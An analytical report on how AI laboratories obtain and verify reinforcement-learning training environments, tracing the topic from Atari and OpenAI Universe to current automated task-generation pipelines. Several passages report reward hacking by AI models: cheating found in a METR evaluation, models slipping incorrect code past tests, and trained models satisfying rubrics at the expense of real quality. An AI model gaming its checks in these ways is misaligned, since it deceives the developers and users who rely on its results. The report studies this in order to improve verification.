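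Bulk training tasks rarely get as much attention as these benchmarks did. Suppose a company wanted 120,000 code tasks, as many as Xiaomi reported, and gave every candidate task three half-hour expert reviews. If it kept the same fraction of candidates as SWE-bench Verified's reviewers did, it would have to review about 408,000. This would take roughly 300 person-years and cost $61 million. A leading laboratory could afford that, but hiring and supervising the reviewers would be difficult, and the SWE-bench audit shows that many faults would remain.

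Direct evidence on training data is more reassuring. Rajan examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding agent. All of them differed from the original fix. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong, and the figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how two AI reviews were combined. The rates in two other public collections were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts, and the samples provide little evidence about tests that reject good work. The attempts also came from data used to train models by imitation, so they don't show what happens after a model has spent thousands of steps learning to pass the same tests.

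The error rate also depends on how capable the model is. An older model that tried to get incorrect changes past the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks succeeded on 22.4%, while a newer one averaged 57.8%. Both could see part of the correct fix, which a model in training could not, and without it the newer model's rate fell to 32.0%. A verifier that was good enough for one generation of models may therefore need replacing for the next, even if the task is still hard enough to be useful.

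### The price of finding errors first

Verifiers need far more testing before training as tasks get harder. To keep false rewards below 5% of all rewards when the true success rate is 2%, a verifier may accept at most about 0.11% of failures. Confirming this with 95% confidence requires testing the verifier on about 2,800 randomly sampled failed attempts and finding no false acceptances. At Greenblatt's $0.10 to $1 per rollout, those attempts would cost $280 to $2,800, about as much as the task itself.

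A tester who deliberately searches for weaknesses can find them in far fewer attempts. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% by strengthening its environments, without lowering the rate of honest success. But repairs can also fail. Rajan had AI models write tests to close known gaps, and 61.9% of the tests rejected the correct solution. In one trial, an AI judge reported that seven of eight faulty tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one fix.

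Some weaknesses appear only once training begins. In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) therefore recommends small training runs as part of building an environment, with other models reading the attempts for signs that rewards no longer match real success. Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, which sells tools for building and training on environments. Testing for reward hacking in this way adds to the cost of supplying environments, because the builder has to pay for trial runs, review and repairs before a task is fit to sell, and may still have to discard it.

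Much can depend on spotting invalid successes, as a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed. METR (2026) detected more cheating in it than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
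| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. In training, a verifier that missed the cheating would apply the last rule and reward the cheating as success. METR's staff could recheck a limited number of attempts and report their doubts, but a large training run produces far too many for people to read, so any second check has to be automated and will make errors of its own.

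### Work without a checkable answer

Many valuable tasks, such as writing a research report or handling a customer's refund, have no single correct result. Brown describes two ways to train on such work. The first is to start from a known solution and work backwards. A model writes a question that a particular document answers, other models confirm that the document answers it, and the builder removes the document. The model in training then has to find the answer, which the verifier already has. This turns some messy material into checkable tasks, but it doesn't help when nobody knows what a good result would be.

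The other way is to judge an attempt after it is over. Brown argues that mistakes are easier to recognise once their consequences are visible. A laboratory can use a lot of compute to have several models study past attempts, then condense their findings into specific questions for a rubric. A judge that uses less compute can apply those questions to new attempts. If this works well, it shifts much of the cost of verification from expert labour to compute.

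Adding more AI judges provides less information than it seems to. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that their votes gave only about as much information as two independent votes. Brown's example of seven models agreeing that something went wrong may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears. Judges may also get worse as the models they grade improve. One verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

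Training results depend on the quality of the judge. In one comparison, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. When a weak judge graded answers against medical rubrics, the share of newly credited points that the answers hadn't earned rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend, which suggests that better models could solve this part of the problem.

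A better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. Even after the model was trained with the strong judge, other judges who saw the answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of qualities the rubric left out. Rubrics were also better when their writers had a good answer in front of them. In one experiment, the trained model scored 35.9 on a health benchmark with such rubrics and 32.0 without them.

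Some methods don't use a separate checker. One rewards the model according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer after reasoning. On general questions, this separated good answers from bad ones better than rule-based or model-based verifiers, but it still requires the reference answer. Another method treats the model's most common answer as correct. It raised one small model's score on AIME problems from 12.9% to 40.2%, but in longer runs on larger sets, self-generated rewards like these eventually stopped matching whether answers were correct, and performance collapsed.

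These results mostly support the view that judges and rubrics move the limit to the quality of judgment. Judges could still increase supply, because one good judge can score many different tasks, while a suite of unit tests usually fits only one. The amount of trusted checking needed may also be fairly small. In one experiment with self-generated rewards, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the same number were chosen at random.

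## Earlier shortages of environments in reinforcement learning

Much reinforcement learning research in the 2010s used video games, partly because games already compute a score, so researchers didn't have to write a verifier. Researchers still ran short of environments several times. Some concluded, as many people do now, that progress depended on having more of them, but some of the shortages ended for other reasons.

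### Games with a score built in

Around 2012, researchers lacked a shared, varied set of tests. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) argued in *The Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers could tune a method to a handful of benchmark problems, so success on them couldn't show general ability. They wanted varied, interesting tasks made by someone other than the researchers, and chose the Atari 2600, a 1977 console with more than 500 games.

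Their software runs these games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. A small amount of code finds the score and detects the end of the game, and the reward is the change in score. The emulator can run at 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's speed, so learning programs could practice quickly. In the first tests, they beat simple baselines such as random play in 40 of 55 games. By 2015 an algorithm called DQN had reached human-level control in a large fraction of the games, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017).

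Even these ready-made verifiers had faults. In Tennis, a program could avoid losing points by never serving, so the software needed an option to end games early. In that game and two others, doing nothing still scored better than any strategy the learning programs found.

The Atari games gave the field common tests, but they didn't show whether a program could handle anything new. Bellemare and colleagues chose their methods' settings on five games and compared the methods on fifty others, but they still scored each program on the same game it had practised on. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) described this as training on the test set. It held out 11 of 58 levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games for testing. A program that had first practised on the other 47 scored about 3,100 on the held-out levels, compared with about 1,500 for the same method without that practice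 and about 7,400 for people. In OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), a public competition on newly made levels, the best entry scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000.

### Universe, and why OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI released Gym in April 2016. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) describes a growing collection of tasks with a common interface, so that researchers could run one learning program on all of them and compare results. In December, the company tried to turn the world's existing software into environments with a new platform called Universe. An agent saw the pixels on a screen and operated a keyboard and mouse, so nobody needed access to a program's code. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a thousand environments, including 80 small browser tasks such as clicking a particular button or answering a message in an imitation email program.

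Jack Clark, who worked on the release, wrote in his newsletter that "AI's new strategic battleground is about environments and computation" (Clark, 2016, *Issue 19*). He contrasted these with the static datasets that people had thought decisive, and noted that Facebook, DeepMind and Microsoft were all building platforms on games such as StarCraft and Minecraft.

Verifiers were already scarcer than environments. OpenAI had looked through more than 30,000 Flash games and released 1,000, of which only 100 had a reward function. Each game stored its score differently, so the company trained a neural network to read the score from the screen. OpenAI also had more environments waiting than its staff could add.

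In April 2018, OpenAI said it had been unable to get good results from Universe. The environments kept running while the agent chose its actions, they could only run in real time, and reading the state of a game from the screen was often unreliable. At 60 frames a second, one copy of a game takes 49 days to produce 256 million frames, while the Atari emulator at full speed takes 12 hours. Running many copies at once is faster but requires more machines.

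OpenAI went back to emulated console games, where software can find the score in the console's memory. By May 2018 it had over 1,000 of them and a tool for adding more, according to OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018). Agents did well in games that give points for shooting each enemy, though in some they earned points by looping endlessly. But many of the games had rare rewards or required planning more than a few seconds ahead. OpenAI expected these to need techniques that didn't exist yet, so the limit was now the learning methods rather than the supply of games.

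Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on Universe's web tasks, later gave a similar explanation for its failure. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the work came "way too early". An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. In his view, researchers had to build language models first and then train them to use computers.

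The pass-rate arithmetic supports him. Suppose a web form takes ten correct actions in a row. An agent that gets each one right one time in 20 will complete the form about once in ten trillion attempts. An agent that gets each one right 80% of the time will complete it in 11% of attempts. Only the more capable agent gets a usable signal, even though the task and verifier are the same. OpenAI's own tests are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning worked on several racing games in Universe but did poorly on some browser tasks that agents could learn by imitating people.

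### How many levels an agent needs

A program that generates game levels can supply as many as researchers want, so they can measure how many an agent needs. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a simple game in which a character has to reach a coin without touching any obstacles. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, with the same total amount of practice, and tested them on new levels. The figures in the table's second column are rough, based on the about two million levels that an agent played when every level was new.

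| Training levels | Plays of each level | New levels solved, older network | New levels solved, deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 67% | 67% |
| 500 | 4,000 | 71% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 76% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 500 | 78% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 125 | 88% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 90% | 98% |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved 99% of those levels, so their training scores did not show that they failed on new ones. The number of levels needed also depended heavily on the network. The deeper one did as well with 2,000 training levels as the older one did with two million. Estimates of how many tasks a future training run will need, such as Mechanize's 10,000 years, assume that the learner stays the same.

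The number of training levels needed also depended on the task. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, it needed between 32,000 and 64,000 levels to exceed 95% success on new mazes. In CoinRun, the deeper network exceeded 95% on new levels after training on 4,000.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 16 procedurally generated games, called Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents always met the levels in the same order, roughly as in an Atari game. They got through the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

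These results fit the later finding that language models can repeat mathematics problems many times without harm. When CoinRun's deeper network trained on 4,000 levels, it played each about 500 times but did only two points worse on new levels than on familiar ones. Repetition seems safe once the training set covers the range of the test. But these agents never had to play a game they hadn't trained on, so the experiments measure only how many instances of a task a learner needs, not how many kinds of task.

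### Programs that search for useful tasks

Random generation produces many levels that are too easy or too hard. In 2019, researchers at Uber built POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), a system that generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It created new courses by making small changes to existing ones, and kept only those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also moved walkers between courses, since skills learned on one sometimes helped on another. Some of the resulting walkers crossed courses on which the same learning method failed when it trained walkers from scratch.

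The following year, researchers at Berkeley and Google gave this kind of search a more general form, unsupervised environment design. In their system, PAIRED, one program designs mazes and two agents try to solve them. If $U_L$ is the learner's average reward on a maze and $U_H$ that of the other agent, a helper, the designer is rewarded for

$$\text{regret} = U_H - U_L.$$

The designer's reward is the helper's success rate minus the learner's, a gap called regret. If the designer were rewarded only for defeating the learner, it would build mazes with no exit. Under the regret rule, impossible and trivial mazes earn nothing, because both agents fail the first kind and solve the second. If the helper succeeds 80% of the time and the learner 30%, the designer earns 0.5. Z.ai used a similar principle to choose problems for GLM-5, keeping those that its previous model failed and stronger models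 solved. The method relies on a sound verifier, because regret is also high when the helper has found a way to cheat and the learner hasn't.

DeepMind's XLand (2021) applied automatic task selection on a much larger scale. It generated three-dimensional worlds and games in them, with goals such as bringing two objects together or staying out of an opponent's sight. The final agents trained on about 3.4 million tasks, made from 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They earned some reward on nearly all the generated test tasks, and the few exceptions were impossible for people too. They also coped with some games that researchers had designed by hand and kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

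Its successor, from 2023, had more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The agent trained in it, AdA, had a memory of its earlier attempts. On an unfamiliar task, AdA experimented, used the results to adjust its behavior, and improved within minutes, about as fast as human players. It did better with a larger network and a richer set of training tasks.

AdA is the closest precedent for the hope that varied environments will teach models to learn on the job, which Dwarkesh Patel doubts. Practice on many tasks did teach AdA to learn new ones quickly. But all of its tasks took place in one simulated world, with the same controls and physics and a limited set of objects and rules. Most of the $10^{40}$ tasks recombine these parts, so AdA's success is weak evidence that a model could learn an unfamiliar office job in the same way.

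### Why Go had no shortage

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) mastered Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone, without studying human games. A short program can determine which moves in Go are legal, what position follows each move, and who has won. This gives the learner an exact environment that takes very little compute to run, and a verifier that is always correct.

AlphaZero still needed opponents of the right strength, and it got them by playing itself. An equally strong opponent wins about half the games, so each result carries close to the maximum of one bit of information. The opponent improves along with the player, which keeps the game from becoming too easy. An earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days without anyone having to design them.

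Self-play provided opponents of the right difficulty but taught nothing beyond the game being played. OpenAI noted in 2016 that the original AlphaGo could not learn another board game from an explanation of its rules. For language models, the nearest equivalent to a board game is formal proof, where a checker such as Lean applies complete rules, although someone still has to choose statements worth proving. Most paid work has no such rules. Two models could practise negotiating with each other indefinitely, but a laboratory would still need a reliable way to judge how well they had negotiated.

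### Robots and the fidelity of simulation

Robotics researchers could simulate as many tasks as they liked, but they lacked simulations accurate enough that a robot trained in one would also work in the real world. Friction and soft objects are hard to model, and making a simulated Rubik's Cube move like a real one could take weeks. Practice on real robots avoids this problem but is slow. Just measuring a success rate of around 50% to within 1.4 percentage points takes 5,000 trials, or more than 400 hours at five minutes each.

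One remedy is to alter the simulated camera images until they look real. Another, domain randomisation, varies friction, weights, lighting and other conditions so widely that real conditions fall within the range. In 2019 OpenAI used domain randomisation to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, after the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice in simulation and none on the real hand. The hand succeeded in about a fifth of attempts on the hardest scrambles. Varying the simulations partly made up for their inaccuracy, but required a lot of computing power.

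Imitation websites have a similar weakness, since the model that Pandya and colleagues trained on them improved much less on live sites. Language models have one advantage over robots, because a coding environment can run the actual program. It is harder to reproduce the people involved, such as a customer who leaves out an important fact or a manager who changes the request halfway through. A builder can randomise their behaviour too, but this only helps if the range includes what real people do.

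### Three ways out

*Building by hand* worked best when someone else had already written the tasks and the scoring. Atari's programmers had written both for players, so researchers only had to connect to the games. Open-source code that comes with tests is the closest equivalent for language models, which helps explain why published collections contain so many software tasks. Most office software has no built-in score, so people building environments from it lack a ready-made reward, as OpenAI did for 900 of its 1,000 Flash games.

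Hand-built collections also need upkeep. The Farama Foundation, which took over Gym in 2021, reported that it had no maintenance by late 2020 and often failed to install. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), describing Gym's successor in *Gymnasium*, still found that a lack of standardisation often held research back. A laboratory that buys environments from a dozen vendors will have the same trouble unless it requires the vendors to use one interface.

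*Procedural generation* produced levels with almost no extra work, but people still had to write each of Procgen's 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues believed that over 99% of the levels in each game were solvable, a much better record than that of the coding tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The method also works well for puzzles, such as the 400 environments of Zeng and colleagues, and for office tasks in which a program can fill in new names and sums. It is much less useful for producing new repositories and applications, the kind of variety that helped agents most, unless language models can write those too.

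*Pretraining on human text* bypassed the earlier shortage. It gave models enough knowledge to succeed occasionally at tasks that an agent starting from nothing would never complete, which let DeepSeek train R1's reasoning with fewer than 100,000 questions. Today's shortage concerns tasks for models already trained on most of the available text, and no second source of that size and breadth is in sight. A better learner could still reduce the number of environments needed, as the deeper network did in CoinRun.

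Clark's 2016 forecast is a reason to take that possibility seriously. He was right about computation, but the largest advance of the next few years came from static text, and the game platforms he listed played little part in it. The parallel with today is incomplete because current models improve when they practise in new environments, whereas Universe's agents could learn little from many of its browser tasks, however many OpenAI added. Laboratories that buy environments now are therefore less likely to be buying too early, although more efficient learning methods could leave them with far more tasks than they need.

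## Whether AI can build its own training environments

Language models can write new applications, tasks and tests, whereas the programs that generated game levels in the 2010s could only vary an existing game. If the models do this well enough, laboratories could use computing power to produce environments directly, and the shortage of skilled builders would matter much less.

### The case for automation, and Mechanize's doubt

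Optimists point out that an environment is mostly software, which models now write well. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to produce 1,000 environments of about 2,000 lines of code each, for about 57 cents apiece. The model that builds a task also doesn't need to know how to solve it. For example, it can take a working web server, damage its settings and ask the model being trained to get it running again. The check that the server passed before the damage then serves as the verifier. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* counts tasks made this way among the most realistic. If better environments produce a better model, that model can then build the next set.

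Greenblatt accepted in 2025 that AI building its own training environments could make progress faster than exponential. He expected this effect to build up gradually, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before models could build good ones alone.

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize expected a shift from cheap generated tasks to expert-made ones, because a poor task wastes the compute spent on it. Wang and colleagues' generated tasks cost about 6 cents each, with ten tasks per environment. By one estimate, 14% of those tasks can't be completed. If each use of a task took $480 of compute, as Erdil and colleagues assumed for 2026, a laboratory would waste an average of $67 per task, more than a thousand times what it paid to generate it. The actual waste was far smaller, because Wang and colleagues' tasks are much shorter than those Erdil and colleagues had in mind.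 Still, generating a task now costs so little that the main expense is finding out whether the task is good.

### How a pipeline makes a task

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to get better at rescheduling. A second language model, the generator, proposes a clinic's appointment system. It designs database tables for doctors, patients and appointments, fills them with invented records, and writes tools for finding free slots and moving appointments. Then it writes a task in which one doctor is away on Thursday and the model being trained must move each of her patients to the earliest free slot the following week.

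The generator also writes a reference solution, here a list of tool calls, and tests that inspect the database afterwards. The tests might require that no Thursday appointments remain, that nobody has two appointments at once, and that all other records are unchanged. The pipeline checks that the tests fail on the untouched database and pass after the reference solution has run. If either check goes wrong, the generator gets the error message and tries again.

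Next, the model the laboratory wants to train attempts the task several times. The pipeline drops tasks the model always or never solves, and removes near-copies of existing tasks. If 64 attempts cost $6 to $64, as Greenblatt's figures imply, and half the tasks fail this filter, each surviving task costs about $13 to $128. That is still cheaper than most human-made tasks, but hundreds of times the cost of generation alone.

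A passing reference solution shows that the task is possible and that the tests accept at least one correct answer, but not that they reject wrong ones. If the generator left out a test for double bookings, the task could still pass every stage, and training would reward a model that double-books patients.

Pipelines differ in the order of these steps. Wang and colleagues generate the tasks before the database, so that the database contains what the tasks need. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) generate the database first and derive tasks from it. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes AutoWebWorld, which defines a website as a fixed set of states and the moves between them. A program can then list possible routes through the site, so a solution exists before anyone writes the task.

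### What three pipelines produced

| | *Agent World Model* | *EnvScaler* | *Envs-FORGE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 100 names of popular domains | Existing collections of tasks | 100 existing tasks |
| Output | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks | 191 environments, about 7,000 tasks | 100 environments with one task each |
| Main check before training | The code runs | At least 85% of 100 test rounds go as expected | The reference solution passes the tests |
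| Reported cost | $0.57 per environment | $1.02 per environment, plus $0.06 per task | 28,811 tokens per environment |

In *Agent World Model*, 87% to 88% of attempts succeeded at each of three stages: creating the database, filling it, and writing the environment's code. If failures at different stages were independent, about two-thirds of environments would pass all three without a repair. Most failures needed only one retry. *Envs-FORGE* had a stricter test and a lower yield. It made 291 attempts, built 203 environments and accepted 100.

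Code that runs can still be faulty. Wang and colleagues had two AI judges inspect 100 of their environments. The judges found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, and judged 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible to complete. For *EnvScaler*, those task figures were 57.1% and 46.8%. Wang and colleagues were assessing a rival system, but the pipelines' designs make a gap plausible. Song and colleagues, who built *EnvScaler*, spent three-quarters of the cost of each environment on testing, with one model calling the tools and another judging whether they behaved correctly. These tests show whether each tool works, but not whether the tools are enough to complete a particular task.

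Changing the generator reduced some of these problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced working environment code 99% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5 and 77% for Qwen3.5, an open model. But the judge found bugs in 89% of Claude's environments, 83% of GPT-5's and all of Qwen's. All three generators are now well behind the frontier, so a laboratory could probably do better today.

Despite the bugs, models trained in these environments improved on tests that the pipelines had not generated.

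| Pipeline and trained model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent World Model*, Qwen3 8B | BFCLv3 (using software tools) | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| Same | τ²-bench (customer service) | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| Same | MCP-Universe (real online services) | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| *EnvScaler*, Qwen3 8B | BFCLv3, multi-turn part | 28.9 | 41.9 |
| Same | Tau-Bench (customer service) | 38.2 | 44.8 |
| *Envs-FORGE*, Qwen3.5 35B | tb-core (command-line work) | 40.0 | 49.2 |
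| Same | SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 | 77.1 |

*Envs-FORGE* adjusts each starting task to the model's ability. Its generator makes a task harder if the model almost always solves it, simpler if the model almost never does, and otherwise varies it at about the same difficulty. On tb-core, the best method that applied the same kind of rewrite to every task reached 46.8%, so adjusting difficulty accounts for at most 2.4 of the 9.2 points gained. The selection rule assumes that making a task harder or easier shifts the pass rate by a fixed amount, up to 25 percentage points, but the researchers did not measure this shift.

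These results are weaker evidence that a model can improve itself this way. In *Agent World Model*, GPT-5 wrote the environments and graded the attempts of the much smaller models being trained. In *EnvScaler*, the trained models first imitated successful attempts by a larger Qwen model, and this imitation accounted for 8.1 of the 13.0 points that the 8-billion-weight model gained on BFCLv3. A frontier laboratory has no stronger model to imitate. The *Agent World Model* gains were also concentrated in easy tasks. Accuracy on BFCLv3 rose by 26.7 points on tasks that needed few tool calls, but by only 1.1 points on those that needed the most.

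### When half the tasks can't be done

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many generated web tasks could be completed before and after checking. A language model generated 500 websites for shopping, banking, healthcare and other uses, each with 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks. For each task, a program searched for a sequence of actions of limited length that would complete it, and it found one for 48.6% of the tasks. Typical faults were broken links, contradictory prices or dates on different pages, and missing buttons.

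One method converts each website into an explicit list of pages, links, records and permitted database changes. It uses fixed rules and AI checkers to find faults, repairs the most serious ones, and checks again. The share of tasks that could be completed rose to 90.7% after three rounds and eventually reached 94.8%. The process took about 18 minutes per site.

| Checking method | Tasks with a working solution | Tasks people completed |
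|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules only | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One AI checker | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Majority vote of five AI checks | 79.6% | 69.1% |
| AutoGen, a general system of cooperating AI agents | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Full method | 94.8% | 91.4% |

The repair loop is designed to continue until every task has a working solution, so the 94.8% partly measures how well the loop met its own target. The human results are a more independent check, and they also improved greatly. With AutoGen, people completed slightly more tasks than the program had found solutions for, so the automatic search probably misses some valid solutions.

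The agent also learned more from better environments. With the full method, it completed 58.7% of tasks on held-out sites. When the researchers removed the check that tasks were possible, the share of tasks with a working solution fell to 75.6%, and the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%.

That agent had fewer than 10 million weights, about 1/400 as many as the smallest model in *Agent World Model*, and it chose from a list of actions on each page. Impossible tasks might do less harm to a language model trained with GRPO, because they waste compute without changing the model's weights. The held-out sites also came from the same generator as the training sites, although Zhang and colleagues report better transfer to three established web benchmarks too.

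Checking attempts well matters as much as checking the environments. Wang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-weight model with three kinds of verifier. It scored 55.5 on BFCLv3 when an AI judge alone graded its attempts, 60.0 when code inspected the database, and 65.9 when the judge also saw the code's findings. They explain that code alone sometimes rejected good attempts because of faults in the environment, while the judge alone had no reliable record of what had changed. Bugs in an environment therefore make verification more expensive, though the combined verifier cost only about $1.80 for a training step with 1,024 attempts.

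### Models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 system, one language model both invents short programming problems and solves them. For example, it might write a program and an input, then try to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer, so nobody has to supply questions or solutions. Later work applied the idea to real software by having a model plant bugs in a repository and then learn to repair them.

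The problem-setter needs a reward too. If $p$ is the solver's pass rate on a problem, *Absolute Zero* gives the setter $1-p$, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. GenEnv, described in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, instead gives the highest reward to tasks the learner solves about half the time. *Envs-FORGE* uses a curve of the same shape to choose how to rewrite a task:

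$$F(p) = \exp\left(-\frac{(p-0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right).$$

| Pass rate | $1-p$ | $F(p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The difference matters most when the verifier makes mistakes. If a problem is impossible but the verifier wrongly accepts 2% of attempts, the rule $1-p$ gives the setter almost the maximum reward, so the setter would learn to produce more broken problems. *Absolute Zero* largely avoids this because running a short program gives an exact answer, but the same rule would be risky with office tasks and AI-written tests. Aiming for a 50% pass rate would give the setter almost no reward for the impossible problem, but it would still favour tasks that the model could cheat on half the time.

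Neither rule rewards usefulness or variety. A setter could satisfy both with endless variations on one awkward puzzle, or drift towards problems nobody needs solved. Starting from real repositories reduces the second risk, since the code at least does something people wanted. Builders add separate rules for variety. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and limited how many environments could come from any one category. By their measures, later environments differed from one another about as much as early ones did. Even so, the benefit of adding more can shrink. The average score of Agent-World, another system described in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, roughly doubled with the first few hundred environments, then levelled off.

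Agent-World also uses the model's results to choose new tasks. After each round of training, an AI agent identifies the environments where the model did worst and writes guidelines for new tasks there. Scores rose from round to round. But experiments with such loops have mostly run for only a couple of rounds, so they don't show whether the gains would continue over dozens.

The difficulty of generated tasks may also be limited. Many pipelines keep a task only if a strong model can solve it, which removes broken tasks but also any task too hard for that model. *Agent World Model* doesn't require this, and models from the same generation as its task generator often failed its tasks. Wang and colleagues' figures for each difficulty level imply that about 31% of the tasks were solved by neither GPT-5.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tasks the judges considered blocked would account for at most 14 of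 those 31 percentage points. But Claude also ran out of its 20 permitted steps on 13.7% of tasks, so the share of tasks that were sound and truly too hard may be small.

A model can create debugging problems that it couldn't solve itself by breaking a working system, because it then knows the repair without having to find it. It can create some kinds of mathematics problems in a similar way, by reversing a calculation. It is harder to see how a model could start from the answer when the task is to design a good experiment or a product that customers will want.

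### Environments run by a language model

A language model can act as an application instead of writing one. The learner sends an action, such as "cancel order 4182", and the simulating model writes what a real shop's software might reply. This takes almost no engineering, and the model can also imitate a customer or colleague. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model played the user, the agent and the environment at once, producing more than 90,000 artificial interactions from a handful of examples.

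The simulation can drift because no database records what has happened. A cancelled order may reappear ten steps later. Li and colleagues cite a study in which trained simulators predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in simple text worlds. If errors were independent and never corrected, such a simulator would complete 8 steps without a mistake 92% of the time, 50 steps 61% of the time, and 200 steps 13% of the time. Simulators are therefore least reliable on long tasks, which laboratories increasingly want.

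Wang and colleagues compared code-based environments with ones simulated by GPT-5, using the same tasks and tools. Across three model sizes and three benchmarks, models trained in the code-based environments had the higher overall score in all nine comparisons. Models trained with the simulator beat their untrained versions in four cases, did worse in four and tied in one. However, Wang and colleagues built the code-based environments themselves, and a simulator trained for the job might do better than a prompted GPT-5. Cost also favors the code-based environments, because at 8.5 steps per task, a training step with 1,024 attempts would need about 8,700 calls to the simulator.

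*ASTRA* (2026) describes a fully automated pipeline that uses simulated tools to produce examples for imitation, with 20% of the simulated calls made to fail on purpose. For reinforcement learning, the pipeline turns multi-step questions into small programs with checkable answers. *ASTRA* rejects simulated environments for this stage because fixed rules can't verify what happens in them.

Code-based environments are often too orderly, and adding deliberate failures can help. Synthetic environments usually assume that tools work and that users rarely interrupt to correct the agent. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 177,700 tool responses from nine public benchmarks and found that 24,510 of them, or 14%, were errors. At that rate, if errors were independent, an agent making eight calls would meet at least one error about 70% of the time. Dong and colleagues therefore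 added typical errors and simulated user corrections to their training. This makes an environment more realistic with little effort, but only for failures that somebody has already recorded.

### How far automation has gone in practice

Published training runs already include some environments built by AI, but these are a minority. Fully synthetic environments supplied about 5% of the agent tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* and 16% of those Xiaomi reported. The software tasks in both were only partly automated. AI agents installed the programs, but the bugs and repairs came from people. Closed laboratories may use a different mix.

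Dong and colleagues automated more of the process. For each of 557 kinds of online service, one AI agent searched for information and built a database, and another wrote tools and tests. The collection has 60 tasks for each service, or 33,420 in total. They used these tasks to produce examples for a model to imitate, but reused the tasks from *EnvScaler* for reinforcement learning. University researchers can therefore assemble large collections without writing tasks by hand, at least for short jobs with clear database outcomes.

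Prices suggest that AI-generated tasks don't yet replace human-made ones. In early 2026, Wang and colleagues were generating tasks for 6 cents each, while laboratories were still paying $200 to $2,000 per task. Laboratories would be unlikely to pay that much if the cheaper tasks improved their models equally well. This supports Erdil and colleagues' forecast so far, although vendors' experts probably use AI for part of the work, and prices don't show how much.

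Mercor uses a lot of AI, but its spending doesn't show that AI is replacing the people who write its tasks. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that the company spends three times as much on inference as on employee salaries. That comparison leaves out most of the experts who produce its data, because they are mostly contractors. Contractors received roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026, and inference spending would match that only if employee salaries for the same period were about $137 million. Mercor also began as an AI hiring platform, so some of its inference may go to screening applicants.

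In 2025, Greenblatt proposed a threshold for when models could build good environments mostly on their own, with people only making suggestions. He guessed that a high-quality new kind of environment takes engineers a few days to build, so a model would need to succeed at 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time. He thought this might take three years, until about September 2028. By May 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was about 3 hours, three doublings short of 24. At the pace Greenblatt later estimated for 2025, one doubling every 3.5 months, models would reach 24 hours in spring 2027, well over a year before his guess.

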